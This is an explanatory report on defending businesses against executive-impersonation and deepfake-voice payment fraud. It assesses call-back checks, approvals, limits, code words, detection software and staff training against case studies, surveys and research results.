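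Such checks exposed the frauds against the British energy company and Arup, but only after the companies had sent money. A call before Arup's first transfer would probably have saved the company HK$200 million.

Passwords and login codes don't help against these frauds, because the person sending the money is authorised to send it. In France, frauds that manipulate the payer cost €516 million in 2025, according to Banque de France's *Rapport 2025 de l'OSMP* (2026). That was just over 40% of all payment fraud, a share that had doubled in four years. The total includes losses to fake chief executives and substituted bank details, but also to fake bank advisers, who presumably target many private customers.

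A company does better to require a call-back check for every new recipient, every change of bank details and every payment above a set amount than to leave it to employees to check when they are suspicious. EBA's *Online financial frauds and scams in an AI world* (2026), a consumer factsheet from the European Banking Authority, lists unexpected calls from unknown numbers and urgent requests for money as warning signs. But real executives also make urgent requests, and a fraudulent call that follows weeks of friendly emails isn't unexpected.

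The protection from call-back checks also depends on how often employees carry them out. Suppose employees complete the check for a share c of the fraudulent requests that would otherwise succeed, and fraudsters defeat a share k of the completed checks. The company then stops c(1 − k) of those frauds. If c is 90% and k is 5%, it stops 85.5%. If employees skipped the call half the time when the chief executive seemed to be in a hurry, and k were still 5%, the company would stop only 47.5% of the frauds that used this pretext.

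### How fraudsters get past the call

The simplest way for a fraudster to defeat a call-back check is to supply the phone number. A respondent to AFP (2026), the latest payments fraud survey by the Association for Financial Professionals, described someone who posed as a client and emailed new bank details. Staff confirmed the details by calling the number in the email. The company's system then failed to save them correctly, so the payment went to the real client. When the fraudster demanded payment, the company sent a wire transfer, which came back because the fraudster's account couldn't accept wires. Staff spoke to the real client only after these two technical failures had prevented a loss.

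Fraudsters can also supply the person who confirms the request. In July 2015 the controller of the American company Principle Solutions received an email about a "key acquisition", apparently from her managing director. Someone posing as a lawyer at a London firm then told her to wire $1.7 million to China. Claims Journal's *Policy Limit Doesn’t Bar Claim for Loss From $1.7M Phishing Scam* (2019) reports that her bank, Wells Fargo, held the transfer and phoned her to ask whether it was legitimate. She called the false lawyer, who said he had spoken to the managing director. She told the bank this, and it released the money. The next day she spoke to the real managing director and discovered the fraud.

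The bank had called the employee it was supposed to call, but she asked the wrong person. The appeal court in the insurance case thought the fraudsters could have foreseen the bank's intervention and had prepared a way around it, according to Marshall Dennehey's *Principle Sols. Grp., LLC v. Ironshore Indemn., Inc*.

More patient fraudsters change the customer's contact details before they request a payment. The Texas Bankers Association's *Call Your Customers Not the Fraudster* (2022) describes a man who emailed a bank, posing as a customer's new finance chief, and gave it a new telephone number. Several weeks later he asked about a wire transfer and signed the bank's agreement. After several more weeks he requested the money. The bank called him back and, when he confirmed the request, sent $548,000 in two transfers.

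In January 2008, another impostor took only five days to steal $243,678 from the Universal City Studios Credit Union, a member-owned lender in California. He phoned and gave a customer's Social Security number, date of birth, mother's maiden name and current transactions, and staff changed the telephone number on the account. The credit union then received a faxed request to send the money to Hong Kong. According to the California Court of Appeal's decision in *Universal City Studios Credit Union v. Cumis Ins. Society* (2012), the signature seemed to match, and the man who answered the call-back correctly answered a series of questions. Two employees reviewed the file before the credit union sent the money. The fraud came to light 16 days later, when the customer's wife called about a loan.

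The insurer refused to pay, and the court agreed. The policy accepted a replacement number only under certain conditions, for example if it had been on file for at least 30 days or if staff had confirmed the change by contacting the customer on the old number. A call to the old number would probably have stopped the false finance chief, who was willing to wait for weeks and so might have outlasted the 30-day requirement.

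A call-back can fail even when the customer's number hasn't changed. The same insurer warned credit unions about fraudsters who had a customer's calls forwarded to themselves. Staff dialled the correct number and saw it on their display, but the fraudster answered. A voice clone is useful again here, because someone who has dialled the right number has good reason to trust a familiar voice. For its largest payments, a company can guard against this by also confirming in person or through a colleague who is with the executive.

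Sometimes an employee calls the right number but pays without completing the check. The chief executive of SJ Computers, an American company, received invoices with new bank details for a supplier. He called the supplier and left a voicemail, but nobody had called back by the deadline the fraudster had set on the invoices, so he paid them, according to Carlton Fields' *Federal Court Rejects Computer Fraud Coverage for Social Engineering Loss*.

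Staff find it hard to stop a chief executive who skips the call-back check, and an impostor can exploit the same authority by telling an accountant that there is no time for a call. The best defence is for the chief executive to announce in advance that nobody may waive the check, including him, so that an order to skip it gives staff a reason to be suspicious.

Fraudsters may also pose as the people who check payments. Banque de France (2026) reminds customers that a bank never needs them to do anything to stop a suspect payment. If a caller claiming to be from the bank's fraud department asks an employee to help stop one, she should hang up and call the bank on a number she already has.

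### Whom Fideuram would have had to call

Il Giornale points out that the fraudsters approached Fideuram's chairman by WhatsApp, telephone and email. The messages seemed to support one another, but he had chosen none of those channels. JPMorganChase advises confirming unusual requests through "a separate trusted communication channel". A separate channel isn't necessarily trustworthy, since the false lawyer's phone call was separate from the WhatsApp message but came from the same gang.

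A call to Intesa's chief executive on a known number, or to the law firm's switchboard, would probably have ended the fraud.

The finance head was in a harder position, because the chairman had himself been deceived and would have confirmed the order if called back. The check has to reach the person who supposedly made the original request, in this case Intesa's chief executive. That would have meant going over the chairman's head, which few employees will do unless a rule requires it.

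### Second approvals, limits and holds

Call-backs make an attack less likely to succeed. Dual approval, which requires two authorised people to consent to a payment, also helps if the second person checks something the first has not. If each approver independently misses 20% of frauds, only 4% of frauds get past both, compared with 20% if the second approver simply trusts the first.

Approvers often rely on the same false information. At the credit union, the employee and her supervisor both reviewed a file that contained the impostor's telephone number. Another respondent to the AFP survey said a fraudster took over a supplier's mailbox and sent fake invoices that passed "all approval steps". At Fideuram, the finance head's consent added little protection because the fraudsters had messaged him too. The second approver should be someone who has had no contact with the requester, and should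 make a separate call-back. Having had no such contact may have helped the back office that stopped the New York investment bank's transfer.

Payment limits reduce the loss from each successful attack. They are the most direct protection against rare but very large losses, because they work even if the fraudster deceives everyone involved. But a limit on each transfer achieves little if the fraudster can ask for another, as happened 14 times after the first transfer at Arup. The limit should apply to the total that a company sends to all new recipients over a day or a week.

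If Fideuram had capped that total at €5 million a day, and the Portuguese bank's warning had still come on the third day, the fraudsters could have taken at most €15 million instead of €95 million. But the cap would also have obstructed a genuine acquisition, so a bank would need a way to lift it, and fraudsters would try to exploit that.

A holding period delays the first payment to a new recipient, for example by a day. This gives the employee time to mention the request to someone or have second thoughts. But a hold is useful only if somebody checks the payment again, using information from a source the impostor doesn't control. Wells Fargo's hold failed because the controller used the extra time to call the impostor.

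Banks can also compare the name the payer enters with the name of the account holder. This helps if a fraudster puts his own account number on a real supplier's invoice, because the names will differ. It does little against a fake acquisition, in which the fraudster supplies both a company's name and its account number. The instructions sent to Fideuram listed companies abroad as recipients, so the names might well have matched.

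### The question that ended the Ferrari call

In July 2024, an executive at Ferrari received WhatsApp messages that seemed to come from his chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The sender mentioned a big acquisition, told him to be ready to sign a nondisclosure agreement and asked for the "utmost discretion". The sender also said that Italy's market regulator and the Milan stock exchange already knew about the deal. The number wasn't Vigna's usual one, and neither was the profile picture, though it showed him in front of the company's logo.

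Lepido (2024), in *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question*, describes the phone call that followed. The caller had a convincing version of Vigna's southern Italian accent. He said he was using another number because the matter was confidential, and that the deal might run into problems related to China and required a currency-hedging transaction. The executive grew suspicious and began to notice slight mechanical tones in the voice. He apologised, said he needed to identify the caller, and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended to him a few days before. The caller hung up. (The book was *Decalogue of Complexity* by Alberto Felice De Toni.)

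Bloomberg saw the messages, but its account of the call comes from unnamed people familiar with the episode, and Ferrari declined to comment. The account doesn't mention a recording or forensic analysis, so by the standard applied to the intrusions above, the use of AI is suspected rather than shown. The executive already doubted the caller and might have refused to help without asking anything, but the question gave him a quick way to check who was calling without accusing his boss of being an impostor.

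The question was a good one because the answer was recent, private and unlikely to be in any database. The credit union's questions, about a birth date and a mother's maiden name, were much weaker because a criminal can buy or steal those details. Even a good question can fail, since the fraudster may have read the two people's messages or the real boss may have forgotten the answer. A wrong answer is therefore a reason to end the call, but staff shouldn't release a payment just because the caller answered correctly.

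If a code word is agreed in advance, employees don't have to think up a question under pressure. The caller must say it first, because an impostor who hears it from an employee can use it on the next call. Code words can also leak, especially if people write them in emails, and they are easy to forget if nobody uses them for a year. Questions and code words both depend on a secret, unlike a call-back.

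New suppliers are hard to verify because the company has no old telephone number for them and no shared memories to ask about. AFP's *From BEC to Deepfakes, Payments Fraud Is Only Getting More Sophisticated* (2026) describes a company that began requiring new suppliers to confirm their bank details in a recorded video call after someone faked a payment request over Slack. The recording may help investigators later, but it proves little about identity because nobody at the company knows what the supplier looks like. Calling a number listed in a public directory would be a better test.

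### The same checks for passwords

JPMorganChase also recommends verification for requests that involve login details. Staff can do this without having to recognise the caller's voice. If someone phones the help desk for a password reset, staff can end the call and ring the employee on the number in the personnel records. If someone claiming to be from IT phones an employee, as happened at Odido, the employee can hang up and call the help desk.

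Call-backs are harder for help desks than for accounting departments because people often need a reset after losing their phone, so nobody will answer the number on file. The desk could then call the employee's manager on a known number to confirm the request, or ask the employee to come in with identification.

The other payment controls also have equivalents for account resets. A company can require a second person to approve resets for accounts with wide access, like the one whose password the M&S service desk reset. It can also delay the use of a newly registered phone or limit what an account can do just after a reset. The device check at ReliaQuest worked like a payment limit, since the attackers could do little with their valid login.

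### What surveys and insurers show

AFP's survey of 2025 payments fraud received 465 responses from corporate treasury staff. Truist, a bank that sells fraud protection, sponsored the survey. Each control's ratings below seem to come only from organisations that use it.

| Control | Organisations using it | Rated very effective | Rated effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for verifying changes to invoices, bank details and contacts | 96% | 58% | 33% |
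| Calling the payee on a number from official records | 94% | 63% | 31% |
| Senior sign-off above a set amount | 94% | 52% | 32% |
| Ban on starting payments because of an email or similar message | 91% | 53% | 35% |
| Passcodes known only to both parties | 42% | 52% | 26% |

Call-backs received the best rating, but the survey's ratings are opinions. A treasurer whose company has never lost money may credit call-backs even if the real reason is that fraudsters haven't tried very hard. The survey also asked about calls to the payee, which are the right check for a supplier's new bank details. In executive impersonation fraud, the payee may be the fraudster's own company, so the employee has to call the executive instead.

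Fraud losses remain common despite these controls. Among organisations that experienced payments fraud in 2025, 48% of those with revenue below $1 billion and 66% of larger ones lost money. These losses don't show that call-backs fail, because fraudsters most often targeted paper cheques, and a forged cheque doesn't prompt a call. Companies that have a call-back rule may also not follow it every time.

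None of this evidence compares losses at companies that make call-backs with losses at similar companies that don't. The AFP survey could hardly support that comparison, because only about 28 of its respondents lacked the control. Deepfake losses would be even harder to compare, since 40% of respondents were unsure whether they had experienced a deepfake. The case for call-backs therefore rests mainly on how they work, which is simple enough to be convincing, and on individual incidents. In the failures described above, the call went to the fraudster, to someone he had deceived or to an answering machine.

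Several insurers make call-backs or similar checks a condition of cover. Intact Insurance's *Social Engineering Endorsement* (2020) pays only if an employee followed a pre-arranged call-back or other established procedure before sending the money, and the company must provide a recording or other documentation. Zurich (2023) requires its British customers to verify requests by calling a predetermined number or by another method, and to keep a written record. Some policies accept a separate confirmatory email, according to Insurance Journal's *What to Know About Cyber-Enabled Fraud and How Insurance Can Help* (2026). Email is a weaker check if the fraudster controls the mailbox.

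These conditions also give insurers grounds to refuse claims. Lowenstein Sandler's *Call Me Maybe*, a law firm's commentary for policyholders, argues that they make recovery very difficult, and sometimes impossible, while companies keep paying for the cover. Miller Nash's *Scam Likely* warns that a bank can follow its own procedures and still lose its cover because the policy required something else. That insurers require call-backs is therefore only modest evidence that call-backs prevent losses.

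Even a valid claim may pay little compared with the loss. Ward and Smith's *Social Engineering Fraud and Your Crime Policy* gives $25,000 to $250,000 as the common range of policy limits for this kind of fraud. The smallest of the six losses listed in the New York case was more than ten times the higher figure.

Call-backs by a company's staff cannot stop all funds transfer fraud. Coalition's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) attributes 71% of the insurer's funds transfer fraud claims to social engineering. In 20% of cases, according to Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026), the fraudsters sent instructions straight to the bank without involving an employee. Only the bank could have made a useful call-back in those cases. Coalition recovered $21.8 million for its customers in 2025 and says that recovery often depends on the first 48 hours, so if a company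 skipped the call-back before paying, it is still worth making afterwards.

### What the checks cost

If a company makes 2,000 call-backs a year and each takes 15 minutes of staff time at $60 an hour, they cost $30,000 a year. They would pay for themselves if they prevented one $1 million fraud every 33 years. A small firm that makes 100 call-backs a year and could lose at most $20,000 would need to prevent one fraud of that size about every 13 years. Both can save time by exempting small payments to recipients they have paid before.

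Delaying a payment usually costs little as well. At an interest rate of 3% a year, holding Fideuram's €95 million for one day would have cost about €8,000. The cost is higher if a real deal has a deadline that day or a supplier stops deliveries. The executive who needs to confirm a request may be asleep in another time zone or on a long flight, so a company can reduce delays by naming a deputy in advance who is authorized to confirm or refuse it. If neither can be reached, the payment has to wait.

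The biggest drawback of call-back checks may be the friction they cause between people, which is hard to quantify. Lowenstein Sandler notes that employees are used to working by email and seldom phone anyone. A junior accountant may be embarrassed to call a chief executive to confirm that a request really came from him, and the executive may be annoyed at the interruption. Brinsa argues that the company should support an employee who holds up a transfer, even if the caller really was the boss. Executives can make checking easier by thanking employees who do it, particularly when the request turns out to be genuine.

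## Detection software and staff training

Employees sometimes skip call-backs, so some companies also buy software that detects synthetic voices, or train staff to notice them. The best detectors make almost no mistakes on studio recordings, but a leading one missed 12% to 24% of fakes on realistic telephone calls. Because fake calls are rare, most alerts would be false. Training people to hear fakes has achieved little so far.

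### How a detector decides

To build a detector, engineers collect thousands of recordings that they know to be real or synthetic. Software turns each one into numbers, for example by measuring how much energy the sound has at each pitch from moment to moment, and a model learns which patterns separate the two groups. The model then scores each new recording, and the detector labels the voice fake if the score passes a threshold. Video detectors work the same way, using clues such as seams around a swapped face.

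Lowering a detector's threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real voices. Researchers often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the percentage of fakes missed equals the percentage of real recordings wrongly flagged. A detector that guesses at random has an equal error rate of 50%.

A detector learns whatever separates the fake recordings from the real ones in its training data, even if that has nothing to do with synthesis. If the fakes happen to contain shorter silences, it can score well by measuring silence and then fail on other recordings. A new voice generator may also leave traces that the detector has not learned.

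Phone calls also make detection harder. A traditional phone line carries only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz, and *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026) suggests that some detectors rely on high-frequency traces that noise or compression easily destroys. Compression can also make a real voice look synthetic. Neural codecs use a neural network to rebuild compressed speech, much as a speech generator does. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) found that such compression made detection much worse, even for otherwise robust systems.

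### Studio recordings and real use

Podonos, a company that evaluates voice software, says in its *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* that vendors routinely claim about 99% accuracy on their own test recordings. To rank the systems, Podonos tests each one on the same 4,524 short English clips, half of them synthetic, and keeps the answers secret. In the October 2026 results, reported in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026), 13 of 28 systems exceeded 95% accuracy, and the top two made only three mistakes each (99.93%). Both of the top systems come from Neural Defend, which employs Selvarajan, Verma and Singh.

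Other commercial products did far worse. Hive missed 30.5% of the synthetic clips, and Reality Defender wrongly flagged 53.7% of the real clips it accepted. Nine of the 11 systems that anyone can download scored between 48% and 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

A secret answer key makes these results more credible than a vendor's own test, but they are weak evidence of how well the software detects fake voices on phone calls. The clips last less than five seconds on average, and the real voices come from public collections of studio-quality speech, which developers may have used to train their software. Most vendors ran their own software and sent in the answers, and under the current rules they see their score before deciding whether to publish it. Podonos has released versions of the clips that imitate phone audio, but has not yet released results for them.

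Sharma and Wang (2026), in *VoxENES 2026*, tested eight freely available detectors on ten speech generators, most of them from 2025. The best detector had an equal error rate of 29%, and half were close to guessing or worse. Every detector had an equal error rate of at least 41% on Seed-VC, a voice conversion system. Voice conversion lets a fraudster speak live in someone else's voice.

Saving the fakes as MP3 files raised the best detector's error rate from 26.7% to 48.4%, while adding white noise lowered it to 17.4%. Noise may have lowered the error rate because the dataset contains altered versions of the fakes but not of the real recordings, so a detector could score better by treating every noisy recording as fake.

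*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on audio and video that people had flagged as possible fakes in 2024, mostly from social media. Three open audio detectors that had separated real from fake almost perfectly on an older test set were close to chance on this collection. The best commercial products correctly classified 89% of the audio and 78% of the video. Even after retraining on part of the collection, audio detectors were about 18% less accurate when music was playing and 8% less with background noise.

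The 89% may be too high, because the researchers used commercial detectors to help label some of the audio. But they tested products from December 2024, so later progress probably explains some of the gap between 89% and 99.93%.

In the test closest to a fraudulent phone call, Microsoft researchers had 80 people phone call-centre agents and act as either genuine bank customers or fraudsters with cloned voices (Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues, 2025, *On Deepfake Voice Detection*). The participants chose their own cloning tools and used many kinds of phone. Set to flag 1% of real voices, the leading detector caught 88.2% of the fakes fed directly into the phone and 76.3% of those played through a loudspeaker. Realistic training data mattered more than model size. A small model trained partly on recordings of phone calls beat models about 90 times its size that were trained only on standard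 datasets.

| Test | Recordings | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selvarajan and colleagues | Studio speech | Best commercial | 99.93% accuracy |
| Sharma and Wang | Speech from ten recent generators, some of it altered | Best of eight open systems | 29% equal error rate |
| Chandra and colleagues | Audio in circulation in 2024 | Best commercial | 89% accuracy |
| Chandra and colleagues | Video in circulation in 2024 | Best commercial | 78% accuracy |
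| Delgado and colleagues | Staged calls to a bank | Leading research system | 76% to 88% of fakes caught, 1% of real voices flagged |

### Why most alerts would be false

Suppose, as an invented example, that one in 10,000 calls to a company is fake, and that a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 2% of real calls. In a million calls, it would flag:

- 95 of the 100 fake calls
- about 20,000 of the 999,900 real calls

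If detection software wrongly flags about 210 real calls for each fake one it catches, its alerts are right about 0.5% of the time. A company that receives 1,000 calls a day, with one fake call every ten days, would then get about 20 alerts a day. Its staff would probably soon ignore them.

The same calculation with measured error rates gives better but still discouraging results:

| Error rates from | Fakes caught | Real calls flagged | Real calls flagged per fake caught | Alerts that are right |
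|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 95% | 2% | 210 | 0.5% |
| Staged bank calls, loudspeaker | 76.3% | 1% | 131 | 0.8% |
| Staged bank calls, direct feed | 88.2% | 1% | 113 | 0.9% |
| Best result on studio clips | about 100% | 0.1% | 10 | 9% |

Screening fewer calls can help more than buying a better detector. Suppose 3,000 of the real calls and 60 of the 100 fake ones include a request for a large payment. If the company screens only these, the detector from the invented example flags 57 fake calls and 60 real ones, so about half of its alerts are correct. The other 40 fake calls, which might include requests for passwords, are not screened.

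The detector would also let through three fake calls along with about 2,940 real ones. If each fake call had a 20% chance of obtaining $1 million, as in the earlier invented example, skipping the call-back after a clean result would cost an average of about $200 per call, compared with $15 in staff time for making it. An alert is therefore a good reason to hold a payment, but the call-back is still worth making when there is no alert.

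A detector can at best establish that a voice is synthetic, which doesn't prove fraud. It would have found no synthetic voice in Fideuram's WhatsApp messages or in the speech of the man who phoned Odido. It could also flag a supplier's legitimate AI voice agent.

### Asking the caller to do something hard to fake

A company can also ask the caller to do something that is easy for a person but difficult for software to imitate live. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) proposed this for cloned voices. Software checks whether the response sounds distorted and whether the caller performed the task. It also compares the voice before and during the task, in case the fraudster switched off the clone. *PITCH* (2024) applies the same principle to calls that use live voice conversion.

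*Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the idea works on video. Six volunteers recorded 108 sessions, 36 with their own faces and 72 with another person's face swapped in live. After sitting still for two seconds, they followed random instructions to turn their heads, change expression or cover part of their face, while a detector scored the picture.

The detector gave a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine session 87.8% of the time when the volunteers sat still and 98.8% of the time when they moved. The complete system, which also checked whether they followed the instructions in time, missed two of the 72 attacks. It also rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions (11%), a rate that would frustrate many real executives.

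Some requests made detection worse than making no request at all. Against one of the two face-swapping programs, covering part of the face lowered the measure from 91% to 84%. That program can leave hands and other objects in front of the face unaltered, which may have hidden the errors the test was meant to provoke. A company that adopts such a test would have to keep checking it against new face-swapping software.

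Attackers also took about a second longer to complete an action, but the difference was too small and variable to identify them reliably. With only six volunteers, all these figures are rough. They also measure what software detected, so they don't show whether an accountant watching the call would have noticed anything.

Passing such a test is evidence that the face or voice is not a live fake. It doesn't prove who the caller is, so a real person posing as a lawyer whom nobody at the company has met would pass. The question that ended the Ferrari call instead tested what the caller knew.

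### Watermarks and authenticated calls

A watermark is a hidden signal that a speech generator adds to its output. Finding one is good evidence that software produced the voice, but a voice without one may still be fake, because a fraudster can use a generator that doesn't add watermarks. Bhatti and colleagues note that watermarking typically relies on being deployed throughout a system, which a company can't arrange by itself for calls from outside.

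Caller authentication checks where a call comes from instead of how it sounds. Phone companies can verify that a caller's number is genuine, which makes it harder to display a false one. But the fraudsters who approached Ferrari and Fideuram used unfamiliar numbers, so verifying them would not have helped. *CallShield* (2026) instead proposes authenticating the caller over the call's audio channel. Authentication cannot show whether a caller is telling the truth or has been deceived.

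### Training people to spot fakes

Short training has done little to help people recognise synthetic voices, though longer training might do more. Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning*, played five examples of fake speech to a randomly chosen half of their 529 participants before the test, and that half did only slightly better than the rest. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, 30 people judged 297 sentences, listened for about 12 minutes to voices labelled as human or AI, and then judged new sentences. Their brain responses to the two kinds of speech differed more after the training, but their answers barely improved.

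Results are better for pictures of faces, though they disagree about how long the effect lasts:

| Study | Participants | Effect on recognising fakes | Later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* | 184 | Overall accuracy 2.8 points above the untrained group | None reported |
| *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) | 1,112 | Two of five methods raised recognition of fakes, by 7.5 and 13 points | Effect gone after two weeks |
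| Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* | 524 | Accuracy improved for most image generators | No significant decline after five months |

The training whose effect lasted taught participants to look for particular flaws, such as misshapen teeth or hair that merges with the skin, and usually worked better when it covered the flaws of one specific generator. This specificity may explain why the effect lasted longer. However, only 342 of the 524 participants took the later test, and they may have been the most interested. Employees also can't inspect a voice on the phone as they would a still picture, and they usually won't know which generator a criminal is using.

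Training can also make people suspicious of genuine material. In the 184-person experiment, it made participants better at recognising fake faces but worse at recognising real ones. The public seems to have become more suspicious even without training. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) found that listeners' accuracy on real recordings fell from 72.7% in 2021 to 64.1% in 2026, while their accuracy on fakes hardly changed.

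Suspicion is useful if it leads to a call-back, but none of these experiments measured whether participants verified or reported anything. Training could even backfire if employees who believe they can hear a fake don't check a voice that sounds convincing.

### Training people to follow a procedure

Training in call-back verification teaches employees which requests need a call, where to find the number and what to do if nobody answers. It doesn't require them to recognise a fake voice, so it won't go out of date as voice generators improve.

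The ViKing experiment offers some indirect support. Volunteers given the strictest instructions disclosed confidential information less than half as often as those told only to be professional. A clear rule seems to change behaviour, at least when the call follows soon afterwards. But the volunteers only had to refuse a stranger, which is easier than phoning the chief executive to check his order. Even a recent warning can fail, as it did at Odido, where an employee let the attackers in only a day after staff had been warned.

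In Bitkom's 2026 survey, only 18% of the 580 companies harmed by cyberattacks named weak security awareness among employees as a major reason the attacks succeeded. Companies could give several reasons, and more of them named poor detection of incidents (59%), misconfigured systems (57%) and weak control over accounts and access (55%).

These answers cover cyberattacks of every kind, including many that don't depend on deceiving an employee, so they don't show that training is useless against fraudulent calls. About 104 companies (18%) blamed poor awareness and about 80 reported damage from deepfakes, so all of the deepfake victims could be among those 104.

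A company with enough finance staff could test the two kinds of training by randomly assigning employees to a lesson in spotting fakes, a call-back drill or no training. It would send all of them a realistic payment request after one month and another after six, then compare how many in each group called the number on file, how many reported the request and how many tried to pay.
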